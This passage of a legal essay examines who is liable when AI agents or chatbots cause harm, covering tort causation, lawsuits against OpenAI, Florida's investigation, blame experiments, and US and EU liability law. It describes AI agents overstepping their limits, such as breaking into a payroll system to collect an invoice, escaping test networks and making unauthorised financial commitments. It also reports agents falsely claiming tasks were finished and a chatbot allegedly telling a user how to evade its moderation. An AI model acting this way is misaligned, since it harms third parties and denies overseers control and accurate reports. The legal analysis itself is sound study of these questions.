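Even if a court treated the agent as a chooser, the developer in version C could still be liable. In 1962, three officers were supervising seven young offenders on an island off the south coast of England. The officers allegedly went to bed, and the boys took a yacht and damaged another one. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords held that the government could be liable to the owner of the damaged yacht. The boys had chosen to escape, but the officers were supposed to be controlling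 them, and taking a boat was an obvious way to leave the island. A developer has more control over a test agent than the officers had over the boys that night.

So the responsibility gap in tort can be the reverse of the one in criminal law. The firm will find it hardest to hold the developer liable in version A, the only version with an obvious offender. The reversal is incomplete, because the firm still has to prove that the developer was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

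### Foreseeability, opaque systems and multiple companies

The developer's best remaining argument in version B is probably that it could not have foreseen the break-in. Courts generally require a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so a lot depends on how broadly they describe that harm. By the summer of 2026, several developers had seen agents get past security barriers to finish a task, but few people had seen one rob a payroll because an email went unanswered. The broader description seems fairer, because the precautions that would have prevented the robbery, such as limiting which systems the agent could log into, guard against getting past barriers in general. In version C the argument is weak on either description, since the developer had told the agent to hack.

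Opaque systems make but-for causation harder to prove. If the firm complains that the developer trained the agent badly, it has to show that better training would have prevented the break-in. It may be impossible to tell which part of the training produced the behaviour, or what the agent would have done after different training. The firm's case is easier to prove if it complains about something outside the model. If the developer in version C left a route from its test network to the internet, the firm needs only to show that the agent used that route, which an engineer can establish from network logs without understanding the model.

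Courts can also draw inferences from the event itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data. An agent's break-in during an errand to collect an invoice looks similar. The break-in is strong evidence that something went wrong but weaker evidence of whose mistake it was, because the user, the operator and the developer all had some influence over the agent.

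Other companies may also have contributed to the harm by training the system, adapting it or hosting it in the cloud. Each can be a but-for cause, since a harm can have many. But the firm will have difficulty if each company blames the others and it can't tell which of them made the decisive mistake. American courts have occasionally helped claimants in this position. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the claimant's direction and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court held both men liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. Both hunters had been careless, however, and the firm may not be able to show that every company in the supply chain was.

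Lior thinks that the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm. This view is harder to apply to open models, which anyone can download and retrain. If a company removed the model's safeguards before selling the agent to the supplier, the original developer could plausibly argue that this change broke the chain of causation, just as the developer in version A points to the thief's conduct.

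### Lawsuits over crimes by chatbot users

Courts are already dealing with claims that resemble version A, except that the AI system gave advice or encouragement and a human carried out the crime. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Many of these arose from users' violence against other people.

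In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit later that month. In a complaint quoted by Courthouse News, it used the language of but-for causation, alleging that the murder-suicide "would not have occurred but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT.

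OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's crime broke the causal chain between its product and his mother's death. But the rule about deliberate crimes is most convincing when the criminal made a free and informed choice. If ChatGPT helped to persuade Soelberg that his mother was trying to kill him, as the complaint alleges, his choice resulted partly from the conduct at issue. This reply to OpenAI would be much weaker if the user had already decided to kill and only wanted information. A North Carolina lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT gave both kinds of help, first fuelling a woman's delusions about her husband and then writing her a "personalized plan" for murdering him.

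The Tumbler Ridge cases are likely to test the exception for foreseeable crimes. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that she got round the ban by opening a second account. The victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports.

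If that allegation is true, OpenAI will struggle to call the shooting unforeseeable, but foreseeing a crime doesn't always create a duty to prevent it. Therapists in California have such a duty because of *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later killed her. In a motion unsealed in December 2026, OpenAI denies that chatbot developers have a comparable duty to warn. The families can answer that OpenAI did more than stay silent, because ChatGPT reportedly told Van Rootselaar how to avoid OpenAI's content moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI replies that the families have quoted her conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

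But-for causation may be harder for the families to prove than foreseeability. They would need to show that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack eight months later. OpenAI also points to a message in which Van Rootselaar complained about a new version of ChatGPT and said she would switch to other AI tools, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 per cent. This raises the possibility that she would have found the same help elsewhere, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT's earlier answers were harmless.

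OpenAI has made a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and wounded six. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. The widow of one victim sued in May 2026, alleging that Ikner had asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest. According to PBS, she argues that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" (Fortune, 2026). A student can find out when the union is busy by walking past it, so that answer alone is a weak but-for cause. A long series of answers about weapons, timing and location would be a stronger one.

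OpenAI also says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI's staff had flagged the user.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will be decided on causation and will depend heavily on the facts of each case. Early rulings have mostly addressed other issues. In April 2026 a federal judge made a procedural decision to let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside his mother's (Daily Journal, 2026). In an earlier case over a teenager's suicide, a judge allowed most of the family's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.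 That judge also rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). None of these rulings settles whether a user's crime against somebody else shields the developer from liability.

### Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI

Florida has gone further than the private claimants by investigating OpenAI as a possible party to the university shooting. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, opened the criminal inquiry on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a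 principal, just as responsible as the person who commits it.

Under this theory the gunman's guilt doesn't protect OpenAI, because an accomplice is guilty along with the main offender. But an accomplice must intend the crime to happen. Uthmeier's comparison, like Paul Ohm's comparison of an AI agent to an OpenAI employee, adds a human who knows what is happening. The state's subpoenas suggest that prosecutors were looking for a real person with that knowledge. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, along with charts naming its executives and managers. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), Uthmeier was considering charges against the corporation itself.

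On 1 June Florida's Attorney General also brought a civil case. His office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It alleges that OpenAI's misrepresentations and carelessness led to mass shooters being "aided and abetted in deadly rampages". These claims don't require the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

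The criminal inquiry has produced less. In early September, Uthmeier called for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026), which suggests he may not be confident in the existing law. At the end of that month, Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) still described criminal charges only as a possibility.

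Private claimants who allege aiding and abetting face a similar obstacle. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use their platforms, because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. Claimants in the chatbot cases can argue that ChatGPT helped the attackers more directly, since it wrote individual answers for them, while Twitter mostly carried messages between its users. But that does not show what anyone at OpenAI knew.

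### Experiments on who people blame

If these cases reach trial, American jurors may have to decide what caused the deaths. A judge will instruct them, but courts also rely on common sense about causes, so it matters how ordinary people divide responsibility between a user, an AI system and its developer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on this question with participants from Britain and the United States.

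Participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. They then rated each party on separate scales from 0 to 100, including how much it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. Because the scales were separate, participants could blame one party more without blaming another less.

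In the three-condition experiment, about 160 people each read one version of the story. In one version, a user named Henry Brown told the AI to break into the bank. In another, he asked it to "generate money quickly" and left it to choose the method. In the third, he only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, after which the AI decided to seek power and hacked the bank. A later experiment, with 159 people in the final sample, added a developer to two of these stories.

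| Story | Mean blame on user | Mean blame on AI | Mean blame on developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| User asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| User orders the hack, after the developer ignored warnings from its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money and the AI chooses to hack, after the developer failed to test properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

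Participants mostly blamed the user who ordered the hack, who resembles the thief in version A. When the AI chose the hack, as in version B, they mostly blamed the AI. It made almost no difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. The user who had only asked for money still got about 50 points, a lot for someone who had not asked for anything illegal. Perhaps participants thought telling a powerful system to make money quickly was careless in itself.

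When the AI had chosen the hack, adding the developer lowered blame on the user from 49.7 to 36.4. The drop is surprising because this version of the story also had Brown go grocery shopping and leave the AI unsupervised. Blame on the AI fell by about five points, which was not statistically significant. When the user had ordered the hack, the developer's presence made no real difference to blame on either of them. The drop in blame on the innocent user was only just significant (p = 0.044) and comes from comparing two experiments with different participants, so it needs to be replicated.

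Earlier work by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues had found that people see one person as less of a cause when somebody else involved has done wrong, which is roughly the intuition behind the rule on intervening crimes. This suggests that participants would blame the developer less when the user was a thief. They gave it 78 points with a thief and 82 without one, a difference that was not significant. But the developer also behaved differently in the two stories. In the story with the thief, it had discovered that its system could suggest ways to attack banks and released it anyway, whereas in the other it had failed to do adequate tests. Knowingly releasing a dangerous system seems worse than not checking, so the developer's worse behaviour may have hidden some reduction in blame due to the thief.

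Another experiment by Carro and Lagnado is relevant to the problem of many companies. When they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, blame on the innocent user fell from about 50 to 28. Neither component was a person or a company, so the result may not carry over to a real supply chain. But it gives the user's defence lawyers a reason to describe the system in as much detail as possible.

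People sometimes blame an AI system less than a human, or about equally. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants gave Brown 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same decision. In 2021, Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer reported that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision in a farming scenario. Mengxuan Helen Qiao and colleagues found in a 2025 study of mental health care that people blamed AI and human agents roughly equally. The AI at Zonda therefore probably received a high score partly because participants contrasted it with a user who had asked for nothing illegal.

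All the Zonda participants came from two rich countries and judged versions of one invented story, with no money or anyone's freedom at stake. They also knew exactly what had happened, which juries often don't know.

Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people remained inclined to hold humans responsible even when the AI chose the crime. The experiments count against the claim that the public finds no one to blame. Participants blamed the AI heavily and the developer even more. But some of that blame fell on software that no court can punish, which is close to Danaher's retribution gap. The philosophers' question was also whether anyone deserves the blame. The developer at Zonda deserved some, because it was careless in both versions of the story. The hard case is a developer that tested its system properly and still failed to prevent the hack.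 If participants gave that developer 80 points too, the result would look more like the scapegoating Danaher fears than like evidence against a gap.

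## Liability for fault: negligence, defective products and the burden of proof

In version C of the payroll break-in, where a developer's test agent takes the money, the firm's most obvious claim is for negligence. Participants in the Zonda experiments were told that the developer had ignored warnings or skipped its tests, but a real firm would have to prove something similar. Federal AI legislation is moving slowly, and Axios counts suits under existing law among the main ways to get compensation in the near term.

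### Negligence in version C

The duty of care is probably the easiest element for the firm to prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that California makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. It is less clear what AI companies owe to people harmed by a chatbot's words, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* predicted that two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides would help settle that. The firm's claim in version C doesn't concern words, and is more like a claim against a builder whose crane has hit a neighbour's roof.

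Breach is harder to prove, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means when a company tests an AI agent. American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). Suppose it costs $50,000 to cut the test network off from the internet, and without this step an agent has a one in 50 chance of getting out and doing $5 million of damage. The expected loss is $100,000, so the developer should have spent the money. If the chance is one in 500, the expected loss is $10,000, and the developer was not negligent under the formula. The result depends on a probability that hardly anyone outside the company can estimate.

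The developer might also argue that its competitors tested in much the same way. Hand had already rejected that kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Several AI developers had test agents escape in 2026, so the precedent would help the firm answer this defence.

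Expert witnesses could help either side. Rutherford (2026) reports in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* that Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer at the security company ImmuniWeb, thinks agents used for security testing will almost certainly go rogue if the safeguards are inadequate, and that he calls powerful models "virtually uncontrollable". Such testimony might excuse a developer whose training failed to prevent the behaviour, but it would strengthen the case against one that gave an uncontrollable agent a route to the internet.

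Congress could supply a standard of reasonable care. In September 2026 senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to require developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Courts might then apply whatever the secretary accepted as reasonable in negligence cases, even if the law gave victims no new right to sue.

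The developer holds most of the evidence. Its records would show how the agent got out, what earlier tests had revealed and who approved this test, and they could also settle causation. The injured firm can demand these records during a lawsuit, but in federal court it must first set out a plausible case of carelessness, and a judge may dismiss the claim before the firm has seen any of them. OpenAI voluntarily published much of the evidence about the Hugging Face incident, but another developer's lawyers might advise against doing so.

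An agent's own account of what it did is less reliable than the records. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing AI agents that had email accounts and control of virtual machines. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise. One agent disabled its email program to keep something confidential, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. Notes like those the agents left at Hugging Face are useful evidence, but a court would therefore want server logs as well.

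The biggest obstacle may be that the agent caused only financial loss, with no injury or property damage. American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for such losses. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued over lost trade. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, partly because one accident can cause financial losses that spread almost without limit. The firm can reply that it is a single victim and that the agent took its money directly. But claims have also failed where hackers caused direct losses. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers stole the details of about 2.4 million payment cards from a supermarket chain, and a federal appeals court refused to let banks recover their losses from the chain in negligence. Those banks and the supermarket belonged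 to card networks whose contracts already dealt with fraud. The firm has no contract with the developer, so its claim is stronger than theirs, but it could still easily fail.

Even if the firm wins, a court could reduce its damages because the firm was careless, for example by leaving a password where the agent could find it.

### A claim of defective design

In a product liability claim, the firm would argue that the agent was defective. In most American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. Product liability fits Version C poorly because it mainly covers companies that sell or supply products, and the developer had not supplied its test agent to anyone.

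In version B the supplier obtained the agent commercially and used it to chase an invoice, so the firm has more grounds for a claim. The firm must first persuade the court that software is a product. Courts have often hesitated over this, but a judge let a product claim against Character.AI go ahead, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes. The article also warns that a system that keeps learning after release has no fixed design, so it is hard to show that it was defective when the developer sold it.

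Then the firm needs to propose an alternative design. Better training is one possibility, but its effects would be as hard to prove here as in negligence. The firm could more simply argue that the agent should have asked for permission before logging into someone else's system. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on liability for agents, Yao (2026) points out that the coding tools Claude Code and Codex already require approval for some risky actions. That the feature is already on the market is good evidence that the alternative was practical. The firm would still have to show that the user would have refused permission, but a court would probably believe that, since she only wanted her invoice paid.

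The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter regulation of AI, calls proving a defect a "significant hurdle" in its *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026). It has also drafted a model state law on defective AI. According to its *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026), the law would set out for courts which factors make an AI model defective, including the model's mechanisms for human control. The law would also treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

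### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that US senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle some of these questions nationally. It classifies AI systems as products and defines them broadly enough to cover a spam filter. It also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer couldn't argue that breaking into payrolls fell outside the design because nobody had planned it.

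The claimant can rely on any of four grounds, and has to prove that the failure was a proximate cause of the harm.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Difficulty in version C |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer took too little care over the design and, usually, a reasonable alternative existed at the time of sale or distribution | The developer had not sold or distributed the agent |
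| Inadequate warnings | The developer carelessly failed to warn of a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen when the system left its control | There was no customer to warn |
| Broken warranty | The system did not live up to an express promise | The developer had promised nothing about a test agent |
| Dangerous defect | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, in foreseeable use or misuse, at the time of sale or distribution | The developer had not sold or distributed the agent |

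The developer is strictly liable on the last ground, even if it "exercised all possible care". The other grounds, apart from warranty, require carelessness. The bill makes a defect easier to prove, because a court may infer one from the incident itself if that kind of incident ordinarily results from a defect. Breaking a safety law would make the system defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce, but complying with the law would not guarantee that the developer wins.

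Version B fits the bill's terms well. The developer supplied the agent, the harm came from foreseeable use, and an agent that breaks into a payroll system while doing a lawful task looks defective. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, which removes the obstacle that might defeat the firm's negligence claim.

Version C mostly falls outside it, as the table shows, but the firm has one possible argument. The bill's definition of design includes testing, and a claimant doesn't have to identify an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The firm could argue that testing a hacking agent with a route to the internet met that standard. A court might accept this, but the drafters were evidently thinking about products that companies release, and the best-known break-ins of 2026 came from agents that were being tested.

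The bill calls anyone who uses or operates a system a "deployer". A deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it substantially modifies the system, or when it intentionally misuses the system and the misuse causes the harm. The thief in version A meets the second condition. The developer may also be liable, because the bill covers systems that are dangerous when people misuse them in foreseeable ways.

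In version B the supplier did neither of these things, so a court would have to dismiss it from the case on request, provided the developer was also a defendant and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the supplier would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money from the developer afterwards. This lets the firm sue someone when the developer is bankrupt or abroad, but it is hard on the supplier, which may have done nothing wrong. The bill is oddly lenient towards a supplier whose employee switches off the approval prompts and leaves for lunch, because carelessness is neither modification nor intentional misuse. The firm could still sue the employee or the supplier under state negligence law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

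The bill authorises lawsuits by the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. It elsewhere defines a "person" to include corporations, which suggests that "individual" means a human being. On a literal reading, the firm could not sue, although its unpaid employees perhaps could. This may be a drafting mistake, because the title of the bill's section on developers refers to "harm to business or consumer".

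The bill has made little progress. The tracker wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025 as the latest action. Other members of Congress have since offered alternatives. A Senate discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act in October, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). It is meant to make it easier for third parties, such as the firm, to sue developers when agents cause harm.

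### Objections to the bill

*Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that people should answer for what they do with tools. It argues that Hawley would surely not want gun makers to pay when somebody uses their products to murder innocent people. A federal policy framework that The Fulcrum describes as "light-touch" also holds that developers should not be responsible for a third party's misuse.

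This argument is reasonable for version A, where the thief is the person most to blame. It is much weaker for version B, because nobody misused the agent. A gun maker would not get much sympathy if its gun fired without anyone pulling the trigger.

Reason also quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who says strict liability would have discouraged the kind of experimentation that led to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is a weak example, because scientists can check its predictions in a laboratory before anyone gets hurt, and the bill imposes strict liability only for unreasonably dangerous defects. The worry is more plausible for AI agents. A developer that can't tell in advance what a jury will consider unreasonably dangerous may hold back a product that would do more good than harm.

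Small companies may suffer most. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that laws like Colorado's favour large companies, which can afford the testing, audits, lawyers and insurance. This argument applies only partly to the AI LEAD Act, which requires no particular tests or audits. But a lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant that wins, and a start-up would find that expense harder to bear than OpenAI would.

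The rule on timing is harder to defend. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened years earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this raises concerns about due process and fairness. The rule would let victims of the 2026 break-ins use the new rules, but it can't have encouraged anyone to be more careful at the time, except developers who expected the bill to pass.

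The sponsors reply that innovation and safety are compatible. Their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, emphasises that the bill lets companies decide how to make their systems safe and doesn't prescribe how to build them. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. The comparison is partly fair, but a court can inspect a broken toy and see which part snapped, which is harder to do with an AI system. The bill's rule on inferring defects partly addresses this difference.

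### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has already made a much smaller change to its law. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

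The legislature acted early, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. The committee gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a man he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

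The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as banning all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to protect other defences and evidence, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). Defendants can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or company was at fault.

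So the firm in version C still has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The developer can't defend itself by saying that the agent, not the developer, chose to rob the firm. The law probably also rules out the argument that the agent's choice broke the chain of causation, at least when the developer has nothing else to add. But the developer can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to leave the test network, which is close to the same defence. The law doesn't set how much care a developer must take, and it gives the firm no new access to the developer's records.

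The ban also covers users. In version B, the supplier's employee can't defend herself by saying that the agent acted alone. She doesn't need to, because the firm must still prove that she was careless, and she can answer that she gave a sensible instruction to a product she had no reason to distrust.

### The European Union's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two laws. One would have helped victims prove fault, and the other was to update the EU's rules on defective products, which don't require fault.

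The AI Liability Directive dealt with fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage, and created a "presumption of causality" that defendants could rebut. To use it, a claimant would generally have had to prove that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's behaviour had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed the link between the fault and that behaviour. In version B, for example, the firm might have had to prove that the developer had skipped a legally required safety check, but it would not have had to trace the effect of that omission through the agent's learned weights.

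The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. The announcement came soon after JD Vance, the US vice-president, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have mattered but that the proposal was already in trouble. The technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules, according to the IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. In May 2025 the European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October. The Commission said it would consider a revised proposal or another approach, according to the EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments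 of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

The other law, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), survived. It covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, and applies to products that companies market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

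The directive deals with the problem of evidence more thoroughly than American law does. A claimant with a plausible case can make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Developers can rebut these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which will be harder after the break-ins of 2026.

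These rules would be very helpful to the firm with the empty payroll account if they applied to it. But only human beings can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use professionally

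The firm isn't a human being, and neither its empty bank account nor its employees' unpaid salaries are on the list of damage. Financial losses count only when they result from a listed kind of damage, as when someone loses wages while recovering from an injury. The AI Liability Directive would have been of use to the firm, because it was meant to help businesses as well as individuals, but the Commission withdrew that half of its plan.

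Version C is also difficult because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time, and an American developer testing an agent on its own American servers could probably show it hadn't done that.

The directive is more generous to victims when there is a human offender. Suppose that a criminal uses a defective agent to wipe a family's photographs. The family must show that the agent was defective, and the criminal's use of it isn't enough to prove that. But if they also show that the defect helped to cause the loss, the criminal's role doesn't reduce the developer's liability to them, though it sometimes would protect the developer in an American negligence case.

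### Dividing fault by who planned what

Under these laws, courts mostly look at what one defendant did wrong. Yao proposes that they look instead at how the human and the AI agent shared the planning, and borrow the rules they already use when people work together. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who analyses joint activity as people responding to each other with plans that fit together. Yao argues that an agent can seem to share a plan with its user, who then trusts the agent and supervises it less, but doesn't claim that the plan is really shared.

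People and AI agents interact in three main ways. When a person controls each step, the AI is a tool and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, one side sets the goal or recommends a course of action and the other carries it out. In "autonomous drift", the agent replaces the user's goal with one the user never saw. A court would classify the harmful step, rather than the whole incident, by using the agent's log to answer four questions.

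| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Did a human set an overall goal? | Yes, to steal the money | Yes, to collect an invoice |
| Do the agent's steps connect that goal to the break-in? | Yes | Yes, because the payroll system was another way to get the invoice paid |
| Was the break-in within the agent's declared scope and permissions? | The user ordered it, though the developer's rules probably forbade it | No |
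| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | No, the user had already approved it | Yes |

In version A, the log links the break-in to the thief. He chose the goal and the break-in, so it hardly matters that the agent worked out the details. The developer would be liable only under ordinary product law.

Version B is collaborative planning, because the agent was still trying to collect the invoice. Yao compares the user to somebody who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for how the contractor achieves it. The supplier's employee would therefore not be liable unless she controlled or knowingly approved the break-in. Responsibility would pass to the developer or operator that had left the agent free to act this way.

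Yao applies the same reasoning to a real case. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but a general request for meetings didn't authorise it.

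If the agent in version B had abandoned the invoice and emptied the payroll to rent itself more servers, the case would be autonomous drift. Yao compares this to a "frolic", the legal term for when an employee sets aside their work to pursue personal business. An employer isn't liable for a frolic, so the user wouldn't be liable either. The developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

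The framework gives sensible answers in both versions, but the comparisons with human workers only partly support them. When a contractor burgles a house or an employee causes harm while pursuing their own ends, the victim can sue that person, which isn't possible with an AI agent. The rules for human workers explain why the user should not pay, but they don't explain why the developer should, particularly without fault. Making the developer pay needs a separate argument, for instance that the developer was in the best position to prevent the harm.

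The log may also be less decisive than Yao hopes. The second question relies partly on the subgoals the agent declared, and an agent might describe almost any step as a way of getting an invoice paid. Tool calls and server records are more reliable, but the company being sued often controls them. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or suspiciously selective. That seems right, but it won't help when a log is complete but ambiguous.

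Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard could be more useful to courts than the classification, because it offers a definition of reasonable care, which negligence law lacks. An agent would have to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, legally significant, financially important or likely to affect third parties. It would also have to show how certain it was of its advice, check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. A judge can find out whether an agent had a confirmation prompt without understanding how the developer trained it. In version B, a prompt asking the supplier's employee whether to break into the payroll system would almost certainly have prevented the theft. If she had knowingly switched such prompts off, a court could make her share the damages, but the developer would still have to explain why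 its settings let her switch them off even for a break-in.

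## Liability without fault, insurance and limits on liability

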